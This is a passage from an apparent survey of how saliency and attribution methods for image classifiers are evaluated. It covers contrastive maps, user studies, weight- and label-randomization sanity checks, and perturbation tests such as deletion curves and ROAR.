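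The objection does rule out the broader conclusion that contrastive maps are better explanations in general. A test that tracked the logit would favor the per-class map, and it could be the right test for someone who wants to know where the evidence for "fulmar" lies. Experiments on networks with a planted backdoor, discussed later, compare explained outputs without relying on either score.

Eriksson and colleagues also note that Wang and Wang hardly compare weighted contrast with other state-of-the-art contrastive methods. They accept the defence that many of those methods serve a different purpose, which is to find changes to the input that would change the label.

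### One object or two

Wang and Wang conclude that logit maps are better at locating the object, while probability maps are better at showing the contrast between classes. But when Gu and colleagues tested location, their contrastive version of LRP consistently did much better than ordinary LRP at placing the strongest part of the map inside the box that people had drawn around the object.

The two findings are compatible because what subtraction removes depends on the rival class. If the rival is another object in the picture, such as the elephant beside the zebra, subtraction removes that object and leaves the right one. But when the classes are two names for the same object, as with two seabirds, most of the bird supports both names, so subtraction removes most of it. The contrastive map can then highlight a wing tip or the background. Eriksson and colleagues show a map in which much of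 the support for the winning species comes from a few spots in the background, which they take as a sign that the network may be using something other than the bird. A score for locating objects would count that map as a failure, although it may be more useful than a single-class map for finding out what is wrong with the network.

In *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (2023), Xie, Li and colleagues proposed a method that first contrasts clusters of classes, then contrasts the classes within each cluster. They form the clusters by running the classifier on its training images and grouping classes that often appear together among the top predictions. In one photograph, a network gave "cello" a probability of 0.839 and gave smaller probabilities to acoustic guitar, banjo, violin and electric guitar. Cello and violin formed one cluster, and the guitars and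 banjo formed the other. The first pair of maps contrasted the clusters and showed that they referred to different objects in the picture. A second set contrasted the classes within each cluster, and the evidence for "cello" over "violin" was the bottom of the instrument's body.

They tested this on 10,000 ImageNet photographs by deleting pixels in the order that each map ranked them. They measured the probability of a class multiplied by one minus the probability of the other classes in its cluster, a product that should fall quickly if the map is good. With Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, a standard image network, the average area under the curve was 0.00754 for separate per-class maps, 0.00719 for maps that contrasted each class with all the other top classes at once, and 0.00578 for the two-stage maps. Contrast with a loosely chosen set of rivals therefore improved the score by about 5%, and contrast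 with the right rivals by about 23%. Here too the measure suits the method, because it includes only rivals in the same cluster, which the second stage subtracts.

### Beagles, foxhounds and ridgebacks

The work so far shows that support for two similar classes overlaps, but a contrastive map gives only the net result. *Contrastive Concept Importance*, from July 2026, splits each contribution to the score gap into the effect on the target's logit and the effect on the foil's. In the three-feature example, feature 1's −0.5 would become +5 for raising A and −5.5 for raising B. This is more informative than either the −0.5 or A's own +5 because it shows that the feature raises both logits, and B's slightly more.

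The study used ten concepts per class, taken from the activations just before a ResNet-50's final layer. For beagles and English foxhounds, which the network often confuses, several of the beagle concepts strongly raised both logits and so had little effect on the difference between them. One of these, concept 2, raised the foxhound's logit more than the beagle's, though someone looking only at concept importance for "beagle" would have taken it for evidence of a beagle. Concept 9 was very important for "beagle" but much less important for telling the two breeds apart.

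The network rarely confuses a Rhodesian ridgeback with a beagle. When the ridgeback was the foil, more of the same concepts clearly favoured the beagle, and several raised the beagle's logit while barely affecting the ridgeback's. This supports the suspicion that per-class attributions are most misleading about close rivals, which are usually the classes people ask about.

The study tested each ranking by removing its top two concepts from the network's activations and measuring the change in the score gap. Over 202 pairs of classes, removing the contrastive ranking's top concepts moved the gap further in the predicted direction than removing random concepts did. The contrastive ranking also did better than the ordinary per-class ranking, especially for concepts that favour the foil.

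This test is weaker than it appears from the number of pairs. Normally, only linear steps separate those activations from the logits, and in a linear model a concept's contribution to the gap is by definition the amount the gap falls when the concept is removed. The ordinary ranking also came from a method that measures importance without a sign, so it was unlikely to find the concepts that favour the foil. The comparison therefore partly measures the benefit of using signs.

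According to the paper, the absolute values of the scores should be used with caution because ten concepts can only approximate the original activations, although the order and direction of the concepts held up in the deletion tests. The concepts are also not purely contrastive, since removing the two that mattered most between beagle and foxhound also changed the network's preference for dogs over everything else. In the same test across 12 target classes, the effect on the gap between target and foil was more specific when the two classes were less similar.

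### The strongest foil

Contrasting a class with the average of the other classes can hide a single strong rival, as the algebra for mean contrast suggested. In *Beyond Mean Foils*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. CLIP works as a classifier when given a description for each class. Their September 2026 audit covers 29,651 photographs and two versions of CLIP.

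The audited method divides an image into eight regions, hides each one in turn, and picks the region whose removal lowers the target class's score most. Liu and colleagues kept the cases where the chosen region passed two common checks: at least half of it lay within the box around the target object, and hiding it lowered the target's score more than it lowered the other classes' scores on average. They then looked for any single class whose score fell more than the target's.

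On COCO, a dataset with 80 kinds of object, about 64% of the regions that had passed both checks failed this one. On VOC, which has 20 kinds, 41% to 42% failed. A region could lie on the right object and beat the average rival but still do more for some other class than for the target. Leaving out every class that people had marked as present in the image lowered the failure rates by less than two percentage points, so few of the failures seem to have occurred because the region also contained part of another object. Choosing a different region seldom helped, since none of the eight regions passed in more than 90% of the failures on COCO.

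These rates don't measure how often explanations are wrong about the label, because the target is the largest marked object in the photograph, which is not necessarily the class CLIP would choose. The strongest foil is whichever class loses most when the region is removed, and that class may have been far behind from the start. COCO's 79 rivals also make it easier to find one that loses slightly more than the target, which may partly explain why VOC, with 19 rivals, shows fewer failures. Even when Liu and colleagues counted only cases where the foil lost at least 0.5 logit units more than the target, 35% to 36% of the regions on COCO and 12% to 14% on VOC still failed. Beating the average rival is therefore poor evidence that a region distinguishes the target from any particular rival.

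### What people can tell from the maps

None of the measurements above involved users. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods in studies with nearly 1,000 participants. The methods included Grad-CAM and BagNet, an image network whose class scores are the sums of its own heatmaps. In the main task, participants saw a photograph and an explanation for each of four possible predictions, without class names, and had to pick the correct prediction. Kim and colleagues highlight an accuracy of only 40%, compared with 25% for guessing.

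Participants who saw one prediction at a time with its explanation found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. A per-class map for a wrong label can look as good as one for the right label, as with the two maps of the seabird. A person who sees only one map has nothing to compare it with.

It is hard to tell from the 40% figure whether the maps are faithful. Participants had to find the correct class, which is not always the class the network chose, and an accurate explanation of bad reasoning may not help them find it. Kim and colleagues also asked people to identify the network's output, but mainly as a supplement.

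Xie and colleagues later came closer to testing whether people can tell from the maps what separates two classes. They showed people a photograph, two heatmaps, and the names of two classes that the network tended to confuse, and asked them to match each heatmap to a name. Sixty participants were postgraduates on a machine learning course, and another 60 were first-year undergraduates who had never trained a network. Each person saw only one kind of map.

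| | Postgraduates | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|
| Separate per-class maps | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Older contrastive method | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Two-stage contrastive maps | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Guessing would give 0.5, so people who saw the per-class maps got nothing useful from them, and experience didn't help. They seem to have known this, since the postgraduates rated their confidence at 1.6 out of 5 with these maps and 3.6 with the two-stage maps. Seeing the two per-class maps side by side at least made it clear that they didn't explain the choice, whereas the people in the earlier study who saw one map at a time tended to believe that map.

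The study used only one underlying attribution method, and it tested pairs of classes that the network confuses, where per-class maps should do worst. People's success at matching maps to classes also doesn't prove that the maps are faithful to the network. In one example, a contrastive map highlighted the red cross on a vehicle, and people could match it to "ambulance" over "police van" because they already knew what an ambulance looks like. A map that highlighted every red cross, whatever the network was using, would have scored just as well.

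## Randomization tests of attribution methods

A map that highlighted every red cross would look the same even if the network had never been trained. Researchers can detect such a map without relying on human judgment by replacing the trained weights with random numbers and checking whether the redrawn map changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests based on this idea. One randomizes the network's weights, and the other randomizes the labels it trains on. The weights determine which class wins, so a method whose maps don't depend on them can't explain the choice. It is less clear what passing the tests shows about a method.

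### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test has two versions. The cascading version re-initializes the layers cumulatively, working down from the output layer and drawing a new map after each step, until no trained weights are left. The layer-by-layer version re-initializes a single layer at a time and leaves the others as they were, to find out which layers the map depends on. Adebayo and colleagues ran these tests on Inception v3, an image network trained on ImageNet, which they randomized in 17 stages, and on small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

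The label test compares a network trained on the correct labels with one trained on shuffled labels. The second network was trained until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of its training images. It could only do this by memorizing them, and its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. The test then compares the two networks' attribution maps for the same test images. If someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, the explanations couldn't depend on how scans relate to diagnoses.

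The tests used four measures of similarity between two maps. The first two use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the maps rank the pixels. One uses signed contributions and the other uses absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, and equals 1 for identical images. The fourth compares the directions of the edges in the two maps. Gradient maps scored close to 0 against random noise on all four measures.

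Adebayo and colleagues reported that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but replaces negative values with zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from both failed methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds sharp transitions in an image without any trained model. In one example, Guided Backpropagation gave practically the same map of a child's X-ray for a network trained to estimate bone age and for one with random weights.

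Grad-CAM counts as passing the test, but its maps stayed about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of Guided Backpropagation, which failed. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) also report in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug in the 2018 code kept the maps of both failing methods identical when the randomization reached the early layers. They confirmed that Guided Backpropagation ignores the later layers, but the original claim that its maps never change was too strong. The bone-age example used a fully randomized network, so the same bug may have affected it.

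### Signed maps and absolute values

In maps from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, a bird was still recognizable after several stages of randomization, and the rank correlation of absolute values remained high. But the correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. In the label test, the signs also changed while the digit remained clearly visible.

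The reason is that both methods multiply by the input. Take a linear classifier and an image in which 80% of the pixels are black, with a value of 0, and the rest are white, with a value of 1. For any two sets of random weights, gradient times input gives every black pixel a contribution of 0 in both maps, and gives every white pixel two unrelated numbers. If one ranks the pixels by absolute value, the black ones tie for last place in both maps. With a share $q$ of black pixels, Spearman's correlation is then about

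$$\frac{3q}{3q + (1-q)^2},$$

or 0.98 here, even though the weights have nothing in common. With signed values, the white pixels scatter to both ends of the ranking, and the correlation is about 0.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that the 2018 tests by Adebayo and colleagues used unsigned attributions, and cite a 2018 note by Sundararajan and Taly in which Integrated Gradients passes once the signs are kept. The objection is a little unfair, since Adebayo and colleagues also published the signed correlations, but it matters for anyone who wants to know why a class won, because the sign is supposed to show whether a feature helped or hurt. Integrated Gradients passes with signed values but fails with absolute values, and someone looking at a heatmap of the absolute values could easily mistake a random network for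 a trained one.

### Swapping the class

Another test keeps the network fixed and compares the attribution maps for the winning class and some other class. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, groups this class-swap test with weight randomization, on the grounds that an explanation should change if either the model or the explained class changes. But the class-swap test bears much more directly on why one class beat another.

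Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the correct class with maps for a randomly chosen class, using 200 images per network. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for most methods that modify the rules for passing scores backwards, including common versions of LRP, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods. In one photograph, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked identical. Most of the modified-rule methods also kept producing similar maps after the researchers randomized several convolutional layers.

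Two classes can have similar maps because they rely on the same features. In the three-feature example, the contributions are exact: 5, 1 and 1 for A, and 1, 0 and 0 for C. The two attributions rank the features identically, so their Spearman correlation is 1, although A beat C by 6 points. A's correlation with B, whose score was much closer to A's, is 0.87. Similarity scores ignore the overall size of the contributions, so a high score in this test doesn't prove that a method is at fault. The stronger evidence in Sixt and colleagues' experiment is that other methods found clear differences between the classes in the same networks.

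### Why the maps converge

Sixt and colleagues also proved why some of these methods lose the class. Many versions of LRP, and related methods such as Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation, pass back only the positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose every layer has two units and uses the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.4 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

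Scores that start at (1, 0), for class A alone, become (0.6, 0.4) one layer down, and scores that start at (0, 1), for class B alone, become (0.3, 0.7). After two layers the scores are (0.48, 0.52) and (0.39, 0.61), and after five both are about (0.43, 0.57). The difference between the two sets of scores shrinks by 70% at every layer.

Real networks have a different matrix for every layer and input, but the proof shows that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix under fairly mild conditions. Such a matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The final layer can then change only the scale or overall sign of the map, even though that layer decides the label. Sixt and colleagues measured this in trained networks by starting from pairs of random score vectors and comparing the directions of the resulting maps. In a network with only six layers,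 the median cosine similarity for the positive-only rule was above 0.999999, where 1 means identical directions.

Negative numbers can prevent convergence. LRP's basic rule, which equals gradient times input in simple ReLU networks, didn't converge. DeepLIFT, the only modified method that passed, tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged. However, a common version of LRP that weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by 1 still converged.

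This contradicts Gu and colleagues, who attributed the similarity of LRP maps to the ReLU and pooling layers that all classes share. Subtracting one class's map from another's, as they did, removes the common part, but in the toy network only about 0.002 is left after five layers. According to Sixt and colleagues, the subtraction therefore doesn't solve the underlying problem. But Gu and colleagues got separate maps for the zebra and the elephant, so the collapse can't have been complete in their networks.

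The proof doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation, because replacing negative values with zero is not a matrix multiplication. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes an explanation that covers both Guided Backpropagation and LRP and doesn't require non-negative matrices. Neither the proof nor this explanation applies to methods that use the ordinary gradient or treat the network as a black box, such as Integrated Gradients, LIME and occlusion.

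Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because standard image collections mostly show one kind of object per picture. If a picture shows only a cat, a map that highlights the cat for every class looks correct.

### Competition between labels

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, use the other classes to filter the map. They compute gradient times input for every class. A pixel with a positive contribution to the chosen class stays in the map only if no other class gets a higher contribution from it, and a pixel with a negative contribution stays only if no other class gets a lower one. All other pixels are set to zero. In the three-feature example, the filter gives this result for A:

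| | A | B | C | A minus B | A after competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 5 | 5.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Feature 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The filter improves on A's own attribution by removing feature 1, which looked like the main reason for the label but helped B more than A. It still doesn't show that feature 1 reduced A's lead, and it gives features 2 and 3 the same score, although only feature 2 helped A against B.

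The result also depends on the arbitrary level of the logits. Subtracting 2 from feature 2's contribution to every class changes no predictions, but the contributions become −1, −3 and −2. A's contribution is now negative but not the lowest, so the filter deletes the feature that decided the label. The difference between feature 2's contributions to A and B is still +2.

Gupta and Arora tested the competition filter on VGG-19, a network trained on ImageNet. Whichever layer they randomized, a bird stayed visible in the ordinary gradient times input map, but the filtered map was almost blank. The filter also removed the outline of a 3 from the map for a network trained on MNIST with shuffled labels.

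They expected this outcome because, if the gradients are random, every class is equally likely to have the highest contribution from a pixel. By their estimate, the filter therefore removes a pixel with probability $1 - 1/k$, where $k$ is the number of classes. (The filter also keeps a pixel if the class being explained has the lowest contribution, so the figure should be closer to $1 - 2/k$.) With 1,000 classes, it removes nearly every pixel. Passing the test shows that the filter deletes most of a random map, which is little evidence that the pixels it keeps in a trained network are the right ones. In that case, they argue, the winning logit is often two to four times as large as the others, so the winning class keeps many of its pixels. Apart from simulating a simplified model, they mostly judged the maps by eye.

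Gupta and Arora mention in a footnote that gradients of the softmax outputs looked promising but didn't work well in their experiments. They give no details, so it is hard to tell what went wrong. Wang and Wang later got good results with the gradient of the probability, which combines the classes by subtraction.

### Confounding by the task

An attribution method can produce similar maps for a random network and a trained one without ignoring the model. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network may respond mainly to that digit, which is also what a map of the trained network should highlight.

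In their terms, the task is a confounder, because it affects both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses. They propose measuring the effect of training on the map for an image $x$ over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \left[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\right] \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S(x; M)$ is the map for model $M$, $M_t$ is a model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random model. The probability is of the task given the image.

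Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which the relevant part of the image isn't just the whole object. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. In another, each picture combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label was the class of whichever photograph came from a fixed group of five classes. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. They conclude that both methods pass, and that the tests may be too weak to help choose between them.

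These are a few example maps for two methods, without a similarity score. They do refute the idea that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. But the network in the second task had learned to ignore the baboon whatever the label, so a map that was the same for all five classes could also highlight the espresso. Such a map would pass the redesigned test without showing why the network chose "espresso" over "ice cream".

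The results of a randomization test also depend on the network's design. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and smoothed versions of both on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They scored each combination of method and network by how clearly the maps changed under randomization. All four methods scored 7 on the newest network, EfficientDet-D0, and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of Guided Backpropagation scored only 1, partly because the randomized network produced checkerboard patterns that raised the SSIM. The scores are rough because they come from looking at 15 detections.

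Guided Backpropagation removes negative gradients at ReLUs. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so on that model the method acts like the plain gradient. The same should hold for the many transformers that use smoother functions instead. Guided Backpropagation's failures in 2018 therefore don't show that it would fail on those transformers. The proof for LRP applies to transformers only where the LRP rule used still multiplies non-negative matrices.

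### What survives randomization from the top

Binder and colleagues argue that even a perfectly faithful map should keep some of its structure in the cascading test. They started from conflicting evidence. LRP and Guided Backpropagation looked poor under randomization but did better than gradient methods when the researchers blurred highly ranked regions, a kind of test discussed in the next section. Five of the six researchers had also helped to introduce LRP.

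One reason is that randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers trained. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential after randomization. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a random layer, and every unit in the first group is at least 10 times as active as any in the second. By their theorem, if the first group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the second group's total exceeds it is at most about 3%.

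Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34, the logits of the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with their original values. The LRP map hardly changed, which was correct because the network's output hadn't changed much either.

A second problem is that noise gets excellent scores. For two patches $A$ and $B$ from the maps being compared, SSIM is the product of two fractions. One compares the patches' average values, and the other compares how the values vary within each patch:

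$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

Here $c$ is a small constant. Unrelated noise has zero covariance, so this fraction is tiny, and a method that drew a new random map every time would look extremely sensitive to the weights. Rank correlation has the same weakness. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so this weakness may explain some of the plain gradient's success in 2018.

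Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model should change its explanations, but they object to ranking methods by the similarity score. They recommend using the score only as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization has any effect.

The defence of unchanged structure is convincing, but it doesn't help explain why one class won. Any part of a map that stays the same however the output layer's weights are randomized can't depend on those weights. It may correctly show which parts of the image the lower layers respond to, but it can't distinguish one class from another.

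### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two revisions. Smooth MPRT (the letters stand for "model parameter randomisation test") averages over noisy samples to reduce the effect of noise on the result. Efficient MPRT drops the similarity score altogether. It compares the complexity of the map from the trained network $f$ with that of the map from a fully randomized network $f_R$, using a formula that *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) writes out:

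$$\Psi = \frac{\xi(\Phi(x, f_R)) - \xi(\Phi(x, f))}{\xi(\Phi(x, f))}$$

$\Phi$ is the map and $\xi$ is the entropy of its histogram, which is high when the values are widely spread and low when most are alike. If the entropy rises from 4 to 5, the score is 0.25. *REPEAT* (2024) argues that a high positive score is good because a random network should produce a disordered map and a trained one a more focused map. A method that outputs pure noise for both networks would score about 0, whereas SSIM would reward it. But the score does not measure whether the focused map belongs to one class or to all of them.

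The tests remain in use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists weight randomization as a measure of fidelity to the model, with top-down, bottom-up and single-layer variants. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* applies Efficient MPRT and the class-swap test to classifiers of satellite and aerial images. It still scores the class-swap test with SSIM, so noise can do well in that test.

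The choice of test variant can matter a good deal. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tests a method for explaining how far apart a network places two inputs, such as a bee and a fly. In the top-down and bottom-up tests, rank correlations with the original map were between −0.18 and 0.30. Shuffling only one layer at a time gave correlations of about 0.1 for three of the four layers, but 0.92 for the other. The paper concludes that the maps depend strongly on the model. This seems fair overall, though the maps evidently depend very little on that one layer.

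### Passing because of a shared component

Several conclusions from 2018 have held up. Looking at a map is a poor way to tell whether it depends on the model, taking absolute values can hide a complete change of sign, and in ordinary ReLU image networks, Guided Backpropagation maps are largely unaffected by the layers that distinguish between classes. The later work doesn't support rejecting a method for every task and network after it fails on a few, or preferring one method over another because its maps changed more under randomization.

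Passing these tests is a weaker result than failing them. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of evaluation methods, notes that a change under randomization doesn't guarantee that the original explanation was correct. An attribution can also pass and still be useless for explaining the choice between classes. Suppose training had added 20 to feature 1's contribution to every class in the three-feature example. A's attribution would be 25, 1 and 1. Randomizing the weights would remove the 25, and training on shuffled labels would probably replace it with something else, so the attribution would pass both tests. But the added 20 cancels out when classes are compared, and feature 1 still reduces A's lead over B by half a point.

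The class-swap test would raise a warning here, because B's attribution would be 25.5, −1 and 1, nearly the same as A's. But the test can miss a component that only some classes share. The beagle concepts that also raised the foxhound's logit raised the Rhodesian ridgeback's much less, and would presumably raise a toaster's less still. In a network with 1,000 classes, a class picked at random will usually be about as unrelated to a beagle as a toaster is, and a beagle map can differ greatly from a toaster map while being almost useless for telling a beagle from a foxhound. The runner-up is therefore a better class to swap in. Subtracting its map from the winner's also gives the sign and size of each feature's contribution to the gap between the two classes, which a similarity score doesn't provide.

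## Perturbation tests of attribution methods

Randomization tests check whether an attribution depends on the trained weights, but an attribution can depend on the weights and still be wrong. Perturbation tests change the features that the attribution ranks highly and check whether the model's output moves as predicted. The many versions differ in which property of the contributions they test, which output they track, and how they remove a feature.

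### Removing and restoring features in order

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives formulas for eight tests in one notation. In all of them, $s$ is the score of the class that the model chose for the original input $x$, even after the input changes.

Pixel flipping divides an image into square regions, 9 by 9 pixels in the original experiments, and sorts them by contribution. The tester replaces the top region with random pixel values, then the top two, and so on for $L$ steps. The result is the average drop in the score,

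$$\frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left[s(x) - s(x^{(k)})\right],$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image with the top $k$ regions replaced. A larger drop is better.

Deletion and insertion curves work on single pixels. In deletion, the tester replaces pixels with those of a reference image, starting with those that have the highest contribution, and averages the class's score over all the steps. In insertion, the tester starts from the reference image and restores the original pixels in the same order. A good attribution should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) lists a black image, the average colour and a blurred copy of the original as common references.

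Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from research on text. Let $R$ be the $k$ words with the highest contributions. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score after deleting $R$, which should be large. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting all the other words, which should be small.

None of these tests uses the sizes or signs of the contributions. Deletion, insertion and pixel flipping depend only on their order, so the lists (5, 2, 1), (500, 2, 1) and (−1, −2, −5) would all get the same result, even though every feature in the last list counts against the class. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on which words are in $R$, not on their order.

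Since only the order matters, one can also train a network to produce orders that score well. Schinagl and colleagues replace the sorting step with a smooth approximation and train an explainer directly on deletion and insertion. To keep the explainer from exploiting single-pixel shortcuts, they rank whole regions during training and vary the grid size. A good deletion score is weaker evidence for an explainer trained this way than for a method designed without the test in mind.

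### Predicting the size of a change

Infidelity does use the numbers. The tester draws a perturbation $I$ from a chosen distribution, subtracts it from the input, and compares the change in the score with the change that the attribution $\phi$ predicts:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\phi \cdot I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

Lower infidelity is better, and an attribution's infidelity depends on which score $s$ it is supposed to explain. In the three-feature linear example, suppose each feature equals 1 and the perturbations remove one feature at a time. If $s$ is A's logit, A's own attribution of 5, 1 and 1 has an infidelity of zero. If $s$ is A's lead over B, the correct predictions are −0.5, 2 and 0, and the same attribution has an infidelity of 10.75.

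Faithfulness correlation is less strict. The tester replaces random, equal-sized sets of features and correlates the drop in the score with the sum of each set's contributions. Adding 10 to every contribution raises every sum by the same amount and leaves the correlation unchanged, so the test doesn't check whether a contribution should be positive or negative. Two other tests, PGI and PGU, add noise to the top features and the remaining features, respectively, and record the absolute change in the score, which discards the direction of the effect.

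| Test | What the tester changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping, deletion, insertion | Features one after another, in order | Ranking |
| Comprehensiveness, sufficiency | The top features, or all the others | Which features are at the top |
| PGI, PGU | The top features, or all the others, by adding noise | Which features are at the top |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of equal size | Relative size |
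| Infidelity | Any chosen perturbation | Size and sign |
| Retraining after removal (ROAR, described below) | The top features in a whole dataset | Ranking |

### Which output to track

In the linear example, removing feature 1 lowers A's logit by 5 but widens A's lead over B. A test that tracks the logit can therefore favour an attribution that is misleading about the choice. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better, for the order from A's own attribution (features 1, 2 and 3, with the tie broken in favour of feature 2) and the order from the max contrast (2, 3 and 1).

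| Tracked output | A's own order | Contrastive order |
|---|---|---|
| A's logit | 1.00 | 3.67 |
| A's probability | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| A's lead over B | 0.67 | −0.33 |

Testers would conclude that the per-class attribution is much better if they track the logit, and the opposite if they track the probability or the lead.

Srinivas and Fleuret object to tracking logits for a more general reason. If a logit measures how typical an image is of a class, as in their density model, then the change in the logit after a deletion is

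$$f_A(x') - f_A(x) = \log \frac{p(x' \mid A)}{p(x \mid A)},$$

where $x'$ is the altered image. An attribution passes the usual test for unimportant pixels if the altered image still looks like a typical A, and this can be true whether or not the classifier relies on those pixels to tell A from B. This is why they advise tracking the probability or the accuracy.

Many current tests follow this advice, at least partly. Schinagl and colleagues track the probability of the target class, which is the winning class unless the user names another. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also use the winning class's probability, and retraining tests use accuracy. But Shanklin and colleagues' general definition of the score allows either a probability or a logit.

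Probability isn't ideal for explaining why one class beat another, because it saturates. With two classes, removing features that account for half of a score lead of 9 lowers the winner's probability only from 0.9999 to 0.989. Accuracy is even coarser, since it changes only when a predicted label does. The score gap has neither problem, and it fits Shanklin and colleagues' definition, which requires only that a higher score mean stronger support for the explained output. The concept-deletion tests on beagles and foxhounds measured the gap, and Wang and Wang's blurring tests measured a relative probability that depends only on the gap. None of the eight standard tests includes a foil, a specific class to compare with the winner.

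When the model is wrong, the tester must also decide whether to track the score of the predicted class or the correct one. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists this choice among the design decisions that affect the results, along with the size of the altered regions and what replaces them. If a network mistakes an albatross for a fulmar, tracking the "albatross" score shows where the evidence for the correct label is, but it doesn't test an explanation of why the network chose "fulmar".

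### Images unlike any in the training data

A photograph with half its pixels painted grey is unlike anything in the network's training data, so if the score falls, the cause may be the lost evidence or the image's unfamiliarity.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the accuracy lost when pixels are removed is due to missing information. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. So only about 13 of the 76 points lost were due to missing information that a network couldn't learn to do without.

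Their remedy is to retrain the network after every removal, a procedure they call ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has three steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

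Removing the pixels that a good attribution ranks highest should make accuracy fall quickly. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting and compared 18 attribution methods and variants on three datasets. They also included two rankings that don't depend on the model: a random one and the output of an edge detector.

The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than the random ranking at every level of removal, and no better than the edge detector. Averaging each method over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help. But squaring the values before averaging, or taking their variance, gave results far better than random.

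Squaring the values of a single map, without any averaging, also raised all three methods from below random to slightly above it. Squaring can change the order of the pixels only if some values are negative, so the original rankings must have put the pixels with the most negative contributions last. A retrained network can learn a good deal about the class from those pixels, even though they count against the label. ROAR therefore seems to penalize a correctly signed ranking for leaving them in the image, which makes it a poor test of whether a method separates the features that helped the winning label from those that hurt it.

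### What retraining measures

ROAR evaluates an attribution of one network by training other networks. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if the new networks are less accurate, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the removed pixels were uninformative or other pixels carried the same information.

To support retraining, they used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which depend on the label. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 irrelevant ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made a terrible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they began removing the informative features.

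This example also shows that retraining can hide a model's reliance on some features. All 16 features share a source of noise. A least-squares model fitted to all of them generally gives nonzero weights to the 12 features outside the informative four, because they help cancel the noise in those four. The original model relied on those 12 features, and its predictions got worse when they were removed. The retrained model cancelled the noise another way. ROAR correctly showed that the 12 features weren't needed to predict the label, but a faithful attribution of the original model should have given them some credit.

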